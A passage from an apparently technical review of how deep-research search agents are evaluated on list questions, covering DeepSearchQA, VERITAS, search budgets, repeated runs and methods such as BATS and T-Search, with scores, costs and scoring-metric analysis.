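In the launch results, the Gemini Deep Research Agent gave fully correct answers to 66.1% of the questions, the highest share of any system. Another 10.0% of its answers were fully incorrect, and 10.3% listed every correct item but added wrong ones. The remaining 14% or so must have been partially correct, so answers with missing items were only slightly more common than complete answers with extra items.

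The agent's average F1 was 81.9%, almost 16 points higher than its share of fully correct answers. The gap comes from the 24% of answers that were partly correct, since fully correct answers have an F1 of 1 and fully incorrect ones have 0. The partly correct answers must have averaged about 0.66, which is roughly what an agent would score by finding half of the items and making no mistakes. An agent can therefore have a high average F1 and still return many lists that a user couldn't rely on.

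F1 also encourages some guessing. Suppose an answer has $s$ items, $c$ of them correct, and the reference list has $g$. Adding an item with a probability $p$ of being correct raises the expected F1 if

$$\frac{2(c+p)}{s+g+1} > \frac{2c}{s+g}$$

which simplifies to

$$p > \frac{c}{s+g} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

An agent with an F1 of 0.8 raises its score on average by adding any item that is more than 40% likely to be correct. For the answer "Harvard and Yale", with an F1 of 0.57, the threshold is 29%. Comparing two agents by F1 alone can therefore favor the one that guesses more, even if both searched equally well. Strict scoring discourages such guesses because it credits only a perfect answer. If the agent's judgments about different items are independent, it is most likely to give a perfect answer when it includes only items that are more likely right than wrong.

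Later scores are higher, though different test setups make them hard to compare. DeepSearchQA is still in use, for example in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. OpenRouter (2026) tested the same model with a search engine called Parallel and reported that 77.0% of answers were fully correct, the best result in its comparison as of August.

The setup can affect a score as much as the model does. In the launch results, Claude 4.5 Opus had an F1 of 40.2%, and half of its answers were fully incorrect. Wizwand's *Deep Search Question Answering on Deep SearchQA* (2026), a page that collects published scores, lists the same model at 80 in March 2026. The page doesn't name the measure, but it is probably F1, because the page's 76.9 for Gemini 3 Pro matches that model's F1 at launch. If so, Claude's F1 doubled with no change to the model, presumably because it had better search tools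 or instructions the second time.

Gupta and colleagues describe "premature stopping (under-retrieval)" as one failure, but an agent can miss items for reasons other than stopping early. Three of their examples show agents failing in different ways.

- An agent identified every country that met the conditions, but couldn't find the figures it needed to rank them and estimated them instead.
- GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet with airport rankings, said it couldn't open the file, and stopped. The Gemini agent reached the same data, went on to other sources, and got part of the answer.
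- GPT-5 Pro found the full list of botanists in a library's collection, but didn't remove those who had held a certain professorship.

The second example is the closest to premature stopping because other sources were available, although GPT-5 Pro might not have found them if it had kept searching. Gupta and colleagues label the third example a "stopping criterion failure", but the agent had already found all the names and only needed to filter them. They acknowledge that a score based only on the final answer can't show how an agent arrived at it. An agent could get the right list by guessing.

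### Lists taken from a database

Some DeepSearchQA questions largely avoid the problem of unknown items by naming a data source. One asks for all countries that had between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years, and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. A grader can get a complete list by applying these conditions to the World Bank's table, because the question excludes every other source. Human annotators can still make mistakes when they do this.

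This approach mainly tests whether an agent can find the right table and filter it correctly. An agent that does so in two or three steps gets full marks, even if it could never compile a list from scattered pages. It is right to stop then, because further searching would find nothing more. A low score may mean that the agent never found the table, or that it found it but applied a condition wrongly. An evaluator could tell which from the log.

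The method works less well if the question doesn't restrict the agent to one source. Suppose a designer takes a list of low-cost airlines from a travel database that omits Aero K. An agent that finds Aero K elsewhere would lose points for a correct answer. The list is biased in the same way as one compiled by people, except that its gaps come from whoever maintains the database.

A designer could make the test more like an ordinary web search by hiding the database from the agent and using it to grade the answer. The agent would search a fixed collection of web pages, each mentioning only a few of the items. Every item would have to appear somewhere in the collection. The designer could then calculate what share of the items the searches returned and what share the agent recognized and kept. This would separate items missed in searching from items missed in reading, but the designer would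 still have to restart the agent to learn whether it had stopped too early.

### Hidden items in place of a full list

VERITAS, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, requires the agent to find one hidden item on a list instead of the whole list. It is hard to describe the hidden item without helping the agent find it. If the question asks for a ballad by the singer Jay Chou that came out in 2003, lasts over four minutes and features a piano, the agent can put all of these details into one query and leave most of the searching to the search engine.

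VERITAS instead describes the item by its MD5 hash, a random-looking code of 32 characters computed from the item's text. The same text always gives the same code, but a small change to the text gives a completely different one. The code isn't useful as a search query, and nobody can practically work backwards from it to an unknown text. Anyone with a candidate can easily compute its code and compare the two.

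One task asks the agent to list all the models Google has published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and gives the hash of one model's name. The agent has to collect names, compute the hash of each, and return the one that matches. The grader needs only that one name and doesn't have to decide whether two names refer to the same thing, which avoids some of the errors that affect table grading.

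Wu and colleagues estimate how the chance of success depends on how much of the list an agent has seen. Suppose the list has $N$ items, of which $k$ are hidden targets chosen at random, and the agent has seen $T$ items, also at random. The chance that it has seen all the targets is

$$P = \prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{T-j}{N-j} \approx \left(\frac{T}{N}\right)^k$$

If an agent has seen $T$ of the $N$ items on the full list, the first target is among them with probability $T/N$, the second with almost the same probability, and so on. The chance that the agent has seen all $k$ targets is therefore about $(T/N)^k$, an approximation that works when $k$ is small compared with $T$. An agent that has seen half of a long list has a 50% chance of having seen a single target, about a 25% chance of having seen both of two targets, and about a 6% chance of having seen all of four.

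The benchmark has four levels of difficulty, and Wu and colleagues tested nine models on the upper three.

- Medium tasks give the agent seven lists to compile, one of which contains the target.
- Hard tasks hash a detail of each item, such as the first line of a song's lyrics, so the agent usually has to look up every item separately.
- Extra Hard tasks combine seven tasks of this more demanding kind.

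GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did best overall. The table shows their results for an average attempt.

| Model and level | Success | Searches | Pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Medium | 27.5% | 7.8 | 101.8 |
| GPT-5, Hard | 25.5% | 7.3 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5, Extra Hard | 20.0% | 9.3 | 27.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Medium | 18.8% | 84.7 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Hard | 21.9% | 92.5 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Extra Hard | 3.3% | 125.8 | 9.3 |

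None of the other seven models succeeded in more than about 7% of attempts at any level. With four attempts per task, GPT-5 solved 47.5% of the Medium tasks at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 30.0%.

Of the two leading models, GPT-5 sent few queries and opened many pages, while Gemini 3 Pro did the reverse. Gemini almost always failed the Extra Hard tasks despite averaging about 126 queries per attempt, so short searches can hardly be the cause. GPT-4o is more likely to have stopped too early. It made only about ten searches and page visits per Medium task and succeeded in 1.5% of attempts, but Wu and colleagues did not test whether continuing would have helped.

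Wu and colleagues say that success falls steadily from one level to the next, in line with their formula. But four of the nine models did better on Hard than on Medium when a task counted as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeded. The levels differ in the kind of work they require as well as in the number of items.

### Whether finding one item is equivalent to listing everything

Wu and colleagues argue that finding a hashed item takes essentially the same work as listing everything. They compare it to finding the ace of spades in a shuffled deck, which in the worst case means turning over every card. The average, however, is about half the deck. For a randomly ordered list of $N$ items, a searcher reaches the last of $k$ targets after an average of $(N+1)k/(k+1)$ items. If the list has 100 items, this is about 51 items with one target, 81 with four, and 95 with 16.

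If the target is a random item from the list, an agent that has seen 43% of the list has a 43% chance of having seen the target. Across many tasks, the success rate with one target per task therefore estimates the average share of a list that the agent sees, not how often it sees the whole list. An agent that sees 43% of every list would succeed on about 43% of tasks without completing any list.

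Wu and colleagues tested their claim by giving Gemini 3 Pro tasks with up to 16 targets and comparing the results with those from a test in which it had to list everything. The middle column below shows the formula's predictions if every run covers 43% of its list.

| Hidden targets | Predicted success | Observed success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43.0% |
| 2 | 18% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 3% | 29.1% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 26.7% |
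| 16 | under 0.001% | 22.1% |
| The whole list | 0% | 22.1% |

With 16 targets, the agent succeeded exactly as often as when it had to list everything, so a test with many targets can substitute for one that requires the full list. With one target, it succeeded almost twice as often. In the main benchmark, agents have to find a single final match, so the scores probably overstate how often they could produce complete lists.

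The observed rates also fall much more slowly than the formula predicts for runs with equal coverage, most likely because coverage varies greatly between runs. If 22.1% of runs covered the whole list, the others would need to cover only about 27% on average to bring the overall figure to 43%. Wu and colleagues also conclude that some runs cover nearly the whole list. This supports the view that some lists are available in one place and others aren't. This interpretation assumes that the agent recognized every target it had seen, which requires it to copy the names exactly and write working code.

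Wu and colleagues publish a successful run that shows how little searching a complete list can take when a site has already compiled it. The agent had to find one of Google's models on Hugging Face, but a hash prevented it from searching for the answer directly. It made one web search, then opened an address that returned Google's models as data, hashed the names, and found the match.

An agent may also succeed by guessing. In one Medium task, the answer was "1.19.5", a version number of the software package NumPy. It came from a list of only five versions, so an agent that compiled this list could ignore the other six lists. An agent could even skip the search and write a program that hashes all 29,791 version numbers from 0.0.0 to 30.30.30 in less than a second. Guessing works much less well for targets such as a line of lyrics.

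The agent can also use the hash to confirm that it has found the right answer, which it can't do with an ordinary list request. To limit this advantage, Wu and colleagues let the agent run Python code only once. The agent can still test thousands of guesses in that one program, but it can't check a few candidates, search for more, and check again. The limit also makes failures harder to interpret. If an agent checks its candidates too early and finds no match, it can't run code again to test new ones, so its decision to answer is partly forced by the limit.

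Wu and colleagues label one failed run "premature termination". The agent had to find four of Google's most popular code repositories from their hashes. It made one search, opened several pages, hashed six names, found no match, and stopped. The search was short, but the published log also shows that the agent's program compared the names with four hashes that were not the ones in the question. Unless someone changed the log for publication, the agent would have failed even with a complete list of names.

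VERITAS can grade an agent without a complete list, but choosing the target still requires one. If designers pick the target from an incomplete list of prominent items, an agent that finds only prominent items will succeed too often. Designers must choose the target at random from the full list, so the approach works best with databases such as Hugging Face. Nobody can choose a target this way for a request to find every suitable job vacancy.

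### Measuring early stopping without a complete list

A developer can measure early stopping without a complete reference list by restarting the agent after it stops and checking whether each new item is valid. If the agent first reports 12 valid items and then finds 9 more within its budget, it stopped too early.

Developers can compare two agents by checking every item that either agent returned and using all the valid ones as the reference list. If both agents missed the same items, their measured recall will be too high, but neither loses points for returning a valid item that annotators overlooked.

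Evaluators can also score the search itself. *Characterizing Deep Research* (2026) presents LiveDRBench, a set of 100 research tasks on subjects such as materials, flight incidents and film awards. OpenAI's system did best, with an F1 of 0.55. An analysis of the systems' reasoning found that they covered only about half of the necessary search queries. Low query coverage is more direct evidence of incomplete searching than a low F1, because misreading a page can lower F1 but not query coverage. But it doesn't show that a system would have sent the missing queries if it had continued, because the system may have failed to come up with them.

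## Comparing search budgets

A developer can measure how much a larger search budget helps by running the same agent on the same questions under several limits and comparing the answers. This takes some care, because changing the limit may not change how much the agent searches, or may change other things as well.

### What to hold fixed

A comparison of search budgets should keep everything else the same, including the model, search engine, questions and scoring. The search engine alone can change both the score and the number of searches. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that Liu and Zhu later used, pairs 830 single-answer questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, so researchers can change only the search engine. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with an engine that matches words and 70.1% with one that matches meaning. It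 also made slightly fewer searches with the better engine, averaging 21.7 instead of 23.2. A developer who changed the engine and the budget together could credit the budget with a gain that came from the engine.

The limit also differs from the amount of searching an agent does. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with three different limits on BrowseComp, the benchmark from which BrowseComp-Plus takes its questions.

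| Limit on searches | Searches made | Cost per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 5.2 cents | 10.3% |
| 30 | 13.8 | 8.0 cents | 10.5% |
| 100 | 14.2 | 9.9 cents | 12.6% |

Raising the limit from 30 to 100 added less than half a search per question, so the last row doesn't show what 100 searches could achieve.

Developers can guard against this mistake by reporting how often the limit cut a search off. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) does so for an agent that searches a database of linked facts instead of the web. The agent used up its calls on 118 of 258 questions with a limit of 10 tool calls, but on only 11 with a limit of 30. Higher limits brought no measurable gain. A plateau like this shows where the agent stops using its budget, and more searching might still help if the agent were made to continue.

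### Turns, queries, money and time

Whether a budget counts searches or turns can change which agent appears to use less of it. In the experiment by Liu and Zhu, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 29 searches per question and Kimi K2.6 averaged 27. But DeepSeek often sent several queries at once, so it needed only 19 turns to Kimi's 27. A limit of 20 turns would therefore restrict Kimi more, even though Kimi searches slightly less.

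Comparing models at equal cost can reverse their ranking at equal turn limits. When OpenRouter tested models on DeepSearchQA with Perplexity's search engine, Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher than the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna at every turn limit. But for about ten cents a question, Luna could take up to 25 turns and answered 73.0% of the questions fully correctly, while Claude could take only one turn and answered 38.9%.

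Liu, Wang and colleagues put tokens and tool calls on one scale by pricing both. If an agent calls tool $i$ a total of $c_i$ times at a price of $P_i$ per call, its cost is

$$C = C_{\text{tokens}} + \sum_i c_i P_i$$

The number of tokens read can grow faster than the number of turns, because the model rereads all the accumulated text at each turn. If every turn adds the same amount of text, the model reads $T(T+1)/2$ times that amount over $T$ turns. Going from 5 turns to 25 then increases the reading from 15 units to 325, almost 22 times as much. In practice, the bill rises less steeply because providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed.

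Even this measure leaves out delay and the load on the search system. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) notes the same omission in its own budget, which counts only searches. A tighter limit on searches doesn't always save time. In *Live Web Search Benchmarks*, a post on OpenRouter's site, Patel reports that GPT-5.6 Luna took 140 seconds per BrowseComp question when limited to one turn and 111 seconds when limited to 25. More than a third of the 35 configurations that OpenRouter ran at both one and five turns were slower with one. All of these used OpenAI models, which Patel says make up for a tight search budget with extra reasoning. A limit on turns can therefore change how much a model reasons.

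The best unit for a search budget depends on the purpose. A user paying for the searches needs to know how much money they use, while a researcher measuring how much of the web an agent has covered needs the number of queries and pages. In either case, a ranking at a single limit is weak evidence. *DeepStress* (2026), a test of search agents with unreliable documents, warns that changing the limit on tool calls can change which system ranks first.

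### Tests at 1, 5 and 25 turns

OpenRouter's 2026 tests cover four models and four search engines, with limits of 1, 5 and 25 turns. A turn is a round of searching that can include several queries, each returning ten results. The agents read only excerpts from the results and can't open pages or run code.

OpenRouter's summary tables show the best model at each limit, so a single row can include GPT-5.6 Sol at one turn and Claude Opus 5 at 25. In the table below, each row uses one model and one engine. It shows the share of fully correct answers on DeepSearchQA, with the cost per question in brackets.

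| Model and search engine | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Perplexity | 38.9% ($0.09) | 64.7% ($0.44) | 76.5% ($1.69) |
| Claude Opus 5, Exa | 33.3% ($0.09) | 55.8% ($0.41) | 70.5% ($1.80) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Perplexity | 45.1% ($0.12) | 59.8% ($0.25) | 73.6% ($0.57) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Perplexity | 38.0% ($0.01) | 60.0% ($0.03) | 73.0% ($0.10) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Parallel | 22.0% ($0.003) | 51.5% ($0.02) | 64.0% ($0.06) |

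OpenRouter ran eleven combinations of model and engine at 1 and 25 turns. All eleven did better with 25 turns, by 25 to 42 percentage points. The later gains cost more. For Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity, each additional complete answer cost about $1.35 when going from 1 turn to 5, and about $10.60 when going from 5 to 25.

The rows don't cover the same number of questions. At 25 turns, Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity answered 447 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol with Exa answered all 900, and GPT-5.6 Luna answered only 100. A score of 73% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about nine points, so small differences between models or engines could be due to chance. The question sets could also differ in difficulty. The gains from one turn to 25 are too large and consistent for chance or question difficulty to explain.

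OpenRouter sells the search settings it compares, and presumably earns more when customers search more. Patel's post concludes that the search budget "matters more than any other factor" and ends by inviting readers to try these settings. But OpenRouter publishes its data and testing program, and Patel reports a case where extra searching didn't help. On a set of expert exam questions, GPT-5.6 Sol with Perplexity scored about the same at 25 turns as at 1, but cost three times as much.

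The same tests on WideSearch gave much smaller gains. The table shows OpenRouter's item F1, with the share of completely correct tables in brackets.

| Model, with Perplexity | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8% (13.0%) | 81.4% (18.0%) | 84.0% (21.0%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.1% (11.0%) | 80.0% (18.0%) | 83.4% (22.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.8% (10.0%) | 67.8% (13.1%) | 68.2% (20.2%) |

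GPT-5.6 Sol's item accuracy rose by only 4.2 points, while its cost rose from $0.26 to $0.83 per table. The number of tables it completed rose from 13 to 21 out of 100, an increase that could be chance on its own. But the share of complete tables rose in all eleven combinations that OpenRouter ran at both 1 and 25 turns, so the improvement is probably real.

### Why the gains differ

Part of the difference comes from the strict scoring, which credits only complete lists and can therefore double when the agent finds slightly more of each list. Suppose a question has five correct answers and the agent finds each with the same probability, independently. Raising that probability from 83% to 95% raises the chance of a complete list from 39% to 77%, which is almost exactly Claude's improvement on DeepSearchQA with Perplexity.

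Item accuracy, by contrast, gives a lot of credit to an incomplete table. In one of OpenRouter's single-turn runs, the agent had to list the abortion clinics that operated in 2024 within 65 miles of an address in Fresno, California. It found three of the six and filled in 14 of their 15 cells correctly. The full table has 30 cells, so the agent's item accuracy was 2 × 14 / (15 + 30), or 62%.

The scoring can't explain the whole difference, because the share of complete tables also rose by fewer percentage points than the share of complete lists. With Claude Opus 5 and Perplexity, the share of complete tables rose from 10.0% to 20.2%. Both shares roughly doubled, but WideSearch tables are so large that most still contained a gap or an error.

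The tasks also differ in how much they require more than one turn. Gupta and colleagues designed the DeepSearchQA questions as chains, in which the agent needs the result of one step to carry out the next. One question is which cities have Amtrak stations in the state where LaMotte established a fort. An agent that doesn't already know the state must find it in one turn before it can search for the stations in a later one. By contrast, an agent filling in a table about eight known universities can send a query about each of them in the same turn. A limit of one turn therefore restricts agents much more on DeepSearchQA than on WideSearch.

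Existing lists may help too, since an excerpt from a page that lists a rocket family's launches can fill in many cells at once. A model may also have memorized much of the table, and OpenRouter acknowledges that memorization can inflate scores on public questions. Its WideSearch results include no runs without search, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's 79.8% came from its single turn of searching.

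OpenRouter's agents read only excerpts, which could exaggerate the value of extra turns. An agent that can't open a list page may need more queries to collect the names on it. Chen, Ma and colleagues found that letting GPT-4.1 open documents raised its accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%, though it opened fewer than two per question. A product that can open pages might need fewer turns than OpenRouter's agents to reach the same result.

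### Limits that agents choose for themselves

OpenRouter forced its agents to stop, so its tests show how much short searches hurt the results, but not how often agents choose to stop early. A forced stop is probably more harmful on average than a voluntary one. An agent that is free to continue will often stop after one search because the first results already answer the question, whereas a limit applies to easy and hard questions alike.

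The cutoff itself also causes some of the damage. OpenRouter's *BrowseComp*, a results page for single-answer questions, describes a run limited to one turn in which the agent had to identify the comic character Plastic Man. The agent used its turn on two broad searches and ended without an answer, whereas an agent that stopped by choice would at least have guessed.

Other experiments do show agents leaving most of a large budget unused. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro needed more than 50 searches on only 0.8% of BrowseComp questions. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compares small agents trained by four methods. With a limit of 32 turns, agents trained by two of the methods searched for about eight turns on average, and those trained by the other two for about four. Giving the agents more turns than they had during training never raised their scores by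 more than 0.3 points.

Chen, Ma and colleagues report an even more extreme case. Qwen3-32B, an older model, averaged fewer than one search per question despite a prompt that told it to use the search tool. It answered 10.4% of the questions correctly. When they gave it all the relevant documents, it answered 83.3% correctly, so it could use the evidence but rarely found it. They didn't test whether searching longer would have helped it find the evidence.

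Newer models search much more. Patel reports that with a limit of 25 turns on DeepSearchQA, agents averaged 11.7 searches when their answer was right and 20.1 when it was wrong. Each search turn contains at least one query, so some of the wrong runs must have ended before reaching the limit. A developer looking for premature stopping would want to restart those runs.

### Continuing a search or repeating it

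A developer with eight times the budget can let one search run eight times as long or run eight separate searches. A longer search can build on what the agent has found and look for what is missing, but early mistakes also affect its later steps. Separate searches start afresh but tend to find the same prominent items.

Gupta and colleagues tested repeated runs of the Gemini Deep Research Agent on DeepSearchQA. The last column of the table shows the results they would have gotten if every question had been equally hard and the runs had been independent.

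| Runs per question | At least one fully correct answer | If all questions were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 74.5% | 89.2% |
| 4 | 81.7% | 98.8% |
| 8 | 85.7% | 99.99% |

The actual gains are much smaller because the agent tends to fail on the same questions. Going by the first two rows, a second run succeeds on only about 22% of the questions that the first run got wrong. After eight runs, one question in seven still had no fully correct answer.

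Reaching 85.7% in practice also requires someone to pick out the right answer. Haas and Basu Mallick (2025), in *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, call the measure pass@8, which counts a question as solved if any of the eight runs solved it. They computed it on 200 of the 900 questions. A user without the answer key would have eight lists and no sure way to tell which one is complete. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats such scores as an upper bound on what an agent can achieve by choosing among its own runs.

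The method of choosing an answer from several runs can greatly affect accuracy. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares ways of choosing from eight runs of Tongyi DeepResearch on BrowseComp-Plus. Taking the most common answer gave 62.0% accuracy, while giving more weight to runs whose text closely matched the documents they had retrieved gave 71.1%.

Voting suits single answers better than lists. Eight runs may produce eight different lists, so none wins a majority. If the runs vote on each item separately, an obscure airline that only one run found will be dropped, even though finding such items is the main reason for repeating the search. Merging all eight lists keeps the airline, along with every run's errors.

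Merging the results of two runs can beat pass@2, the supposed upper bound. Suppose one run finds the first seven of Korea's nine low-cost airlines and another finds the last seven. Pass@2 counts the question as failed because neither list is complete, but together the lists contain all nine. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) uses an additional agent to inspect the separate runs and combine what they found. Across six benchmarks, this method beat other ways of combining runs by up to 5.3 points on average, and it added no more computation than one further run.

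On WideSearch, repeated attempts helped with parts of a table much more than with complete tables. Wong and colleagues had Kimi K2 attempt each task up to 128 times and kept the best score. Item F1 rose from about 54% for a typical attempt to nearly 80%, but fewer than 20% of the tasks had a perfect table in any of the 128 attempts. At the model's usual rate, 128 attempts took about 1,400 searches per task. Choosing the best attempt again required the reference table. Wong and colleagues didn't merge the attempts, but a merged table could have been better than any single attempt if different attempts filled in different parts.

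Continuing a single search also has limits. Liu, Wang and colleagues told their agent to use its remaining budget whenever it tried to answer, and let it finish only after it had declined to search five times in a row. Accuracy improved at first and then leveled off. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation, though it studied reasoning problems that don't involve web search. When models kept revising their earlier answers, 53.8% of the sequences got stuck within four rounds, cycling through the same set of answers instead of exploring others.

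An agent can also keep finding new material at a falling rate. In *FS-Researcher* (2026), an agent gathering sources for ten research reports had collected about 21 web pages per report after three rounds, 32 after five and 38 after ten. The gain fell from more than five pages per round between the third and fifth rounds to about one per round over the last five. Model costs roughly doubled between three rounds and ten.

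None of these experiments compares one long search with several short ones on the same total budget for tasks that ask for a list. A developer could do so by giving one agent 40 turns and eight copies of it five turns each, merging the copies' lists, and scoring the merged list and the single agent's list. The single agent should do better when it can tell what is missing, and the copies should do better when the agent tends to get stuck.

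### Why longer searches fail more often

In Liu and Zhu's study, runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as those that ended in a right one, depending on the agent. The pattern holds even among agents on the same question. In an analysis of 4,919 runs, when agents disagreed on a question, those with the right answer had made about 14 fewer searches on average than those with a wrong one.

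Agents can spend more searches on the questions they get wrong even when searching longer helps them, because hard questions lead to both long searches and wrong answers. Suppose an agent faces 50 easy questions, which it answers correctly after 5 searches each, and 50 hard ones. With a limit of 25 searches per question, it answers 20 of the hard questions correctly after 20 searches each, and reaches the limit on the other 30 and gets them wrong. Its right answers took about 9 searches on average and its wrong ones took 25, but a limit of 5 searches would have reduced the number of right answers from 70 to 50.

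OpenRouter's tests show the same two results on list questions. Wrong runs were longer on average on both DeepSearchQA and WideSearch, and the longest run that Patel mentions made 81 searches and still produced a wrong table. But raising the limit increased the scores on both benchmarks. The effect of raising the limit is better evidence of how much searching helps than the length of a run is, because the developer sets the limit independently of how hard the question is.

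Liu and Zhu's comparison removes part of this problem because every agent in it faces the same question, but a question can be easy for one agent and hard for another. An agent that knows the subject may write a good query at once and stop, while a less knowledgeable one keeps searching because it still has no answer. Liu and Zhu accept that failure may cause long searches at least as much as long searches cause failure. They also found that what the searches returned mattered far more than the number of searches. On 366 questions where only some of the agents had found a document sufficient to answer, those agents were right 73.8% of the time and the others 2.2% of the time.

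Chen, Ma and colleagues found the opposite pattern on the same benchmark when they changed the reasoning effort of a single model. With the better search engine, gpt-oss-20b made 1.9 searches and answered 13.4% of questions correctly at low effort, 13.6 searches and 29.9% at medium effort, and 23.9 searches and 34.6% at high effort. Some of the gain may come from the extra thinking, so this doesn't isolate the effect of searching either. But the same model can search more and do better, even though its longest runs may be the most likely to fail.

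How soon the gains level off depends on the questions. *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (2026) finds little improvement after about three searches on three older sets of single-answer questions. In OpenRouter's tests on the harder BrowseComp questions, Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity answered 35.8% correctly at one turn, 66.5% at five and 89.0% at 25.

List tasks differ from both because finding one good document doesn't finish them. Liu and Zhu estimate that a limit of 20 searches would have preserved 86% to 92% of each agent's accuracy, because successful runs usually found a sufficient document early. This assumes that an agent stopped by the limit would give the same answer as it did without one, so the true share may be lower. An agent looking for airlines could also find its first few early, but with a limit it would miss every airline that it would have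 found later.

List length also affects the comparison. Longer lists take more searches and are harder to complete, so long searches tend to end in incomplete answers even when every additional search finds something. Stopping too early on a list has the opposite effect on the averages, because it produces a short search with an incomplete answer. To measure the effect of searching itself, a developer would have to randomly assign search limits to the same list questions and count the valid items found under each limit.

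## Search methods designed to find more results

A larger budget helps only if the agent spends it on searches that find something new. Developers have tried to improve the search itself by changing when an agent may finish, what it looks for next, how many agents share the work, and how they keep track of leads. Most of these changes also make the agent search more. Few tests compare the changed agent with a plain one that does the same amount of searching, so most can't show whether a method makes the agent search better or just more.

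### Rules against finishing early

The program that runs an agent can reject an early answer. *T-Search* (Tsymboi, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that works under this kind of rule. The agent searches a fixed collection and returns up to ten passages of evidence, which another model uses to write the answer.

1. The agent sends queries and reads the results. Each round has room for about 32,000 tokens, and the program blocks further searches once the agent has used 75% of them.
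2. To start a new round, the agent must have made at least five searches and saved at least one passage. It lists which parts of the question it has covered and which remain open, and sets a goal for the next round.
3. The new round begins with the question, the saved passages, the lists and a short summary. The program discards everything else.
4. The agent can try to finish at any time. The program rejects the attempt if at least half of the parts are still open, except in the fifth and last round.

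An agent can still stop early under these rules. The minimum of five searches applies only to starting another round, so an agent can finish after one search. The agent also decides which parts of the task it has covered, and the program doesn't check. For example, an agent looking for Korean low-cost airlines could mark "find the airlines" as covered after finding two.

Across seven sets of English and Russian questions, the trained model's final ten passages contained an average of 56.0% of the reference evidence, compared with 41.5% for the model Tsymboi and colleagues started from. Both models ran under the same rules and five-round limit, so the gain comes from training. Tsymboi and colleagues did not run either model without the rules, so the rules' contribution is unknown. The tests measured how much evidence the models found for short-answer questions, not how many items they found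 for a list.

Tsymboi and colleagues rewarded the agent for recall of the reference evidence, and it made more searches per question as training went on. In preliminary runs, they had tried rewards based on precision or F1, and the agent learned to search less, return fewer passages and finish with incomplete evidence. They give no figures for these runs, but the result counts against the idea that an F1 reward is enough to prevent early stopping. An agent can raise its F1 by dropping doubtful items as well as by finding new ones, and dropping items may be easier to learn.

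A recall reward normally encourages an agent to return everything it sees. The limit of ten passages prevents that here, but there is no obvious limit to set for a list of unknown length.

Running three copies of T-Search and merging their rankings raised the average to 61.3%, but took about three times as much searching. A single copy reached 62.9% when a language model reordered the search results before the agent saw them. Reordering therefore helped slightly more than two extra runs did, although it also requires extra computation.

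### Telling the agent how much budget remains

An agent may leave most of its budget unused because nothing reminds it how much is left. Liu, Wang and colleagues' agent averaged about 14 searches when it was allowed 100. They tested this explanation with a tool called Budget Tracker, which adds a note after every search result showing how many searches and page visits the agent has used and how many remain. The tool also gives advice at the start on how to search with a large or small budget.

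With a limit of 100, the note raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 14.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 12.2% to 14.0%. With a limit of 10, Gemini's accuracy rose from 10.3% to 12.8%, although its average number of searches rose only from 7.9 to 8.5. The number of pages it opened per question rose from 0.6 to 1.1, and the cost per question rose from 5.2 to 6.8 cents. Without the note, the agent needed a limit of 100 and 9.9 cents per question to do about as well. Most of the gain must therefore come from using the searches better.

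A fuller version, BATS, adds planning and checking. The agent keeps a checklist and separates clues that can suggest candidates from clues that can only test them. When the agent proposes an answer, a checking step compares it with each condition, then accepts it, has the agent continue, or abandons the attempt and starts another with a summary of what went wrong. Even after accepting an answer, BATS starts new attempts until the budget runs out, and a model then picks the best answer.

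The table shows what each addition contributed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, with a limit of 100 searches and 100 page visits.

| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Plain agent | 12.6% |
| With the budget note | 14.6% |
| With planning and checking, ending at the first accepted answer | 18.7% |
| The same, continuing until the budget runs out | 24.6% |

About half of the 12-point gain comes from the last step, which uses the rest of the budget. The plain agent had the same limit but left most of it unused, so the first and last rows reflect different amounts of searching.

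Liu and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which the plain agent answered each question repeatedly and a model chose the most common answer. BATS was more accurate at every number of tool calls they tried. On a set of Chinese questions, a version of BATS that stopped at the first accepted answer passed 37% accuracy at about $0.23 per question, while repeated runs of the plain agent cost more than $0.50 to reach a similar level. This is good evidence that BATS searches better at equal cost, but only for questions with a single answer. BATS checks whether an answer meets the question's conditions, so it could accept a list of only two of Korea's nine low-cost airlines because both are correct.

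### Searching again for what is missing

A program can also start another search aimed at the gaps in the first. In *LLatrieval* (2023), a language model checks whether the documents found so far are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, it writes a new query for the missing information. *RVR* ("retrieve-verify-retrieve"; Qian, Chen and Choi, 2026) applies a similar idea to questions with many answers.

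1. A search engine returns 100 short Wikipedia passages for the question.
2. A language model reads each passage and keeps those that seem relevant.
3. The program adds the first few of these, usually three or six, to the question and uses the combined text as a new query.
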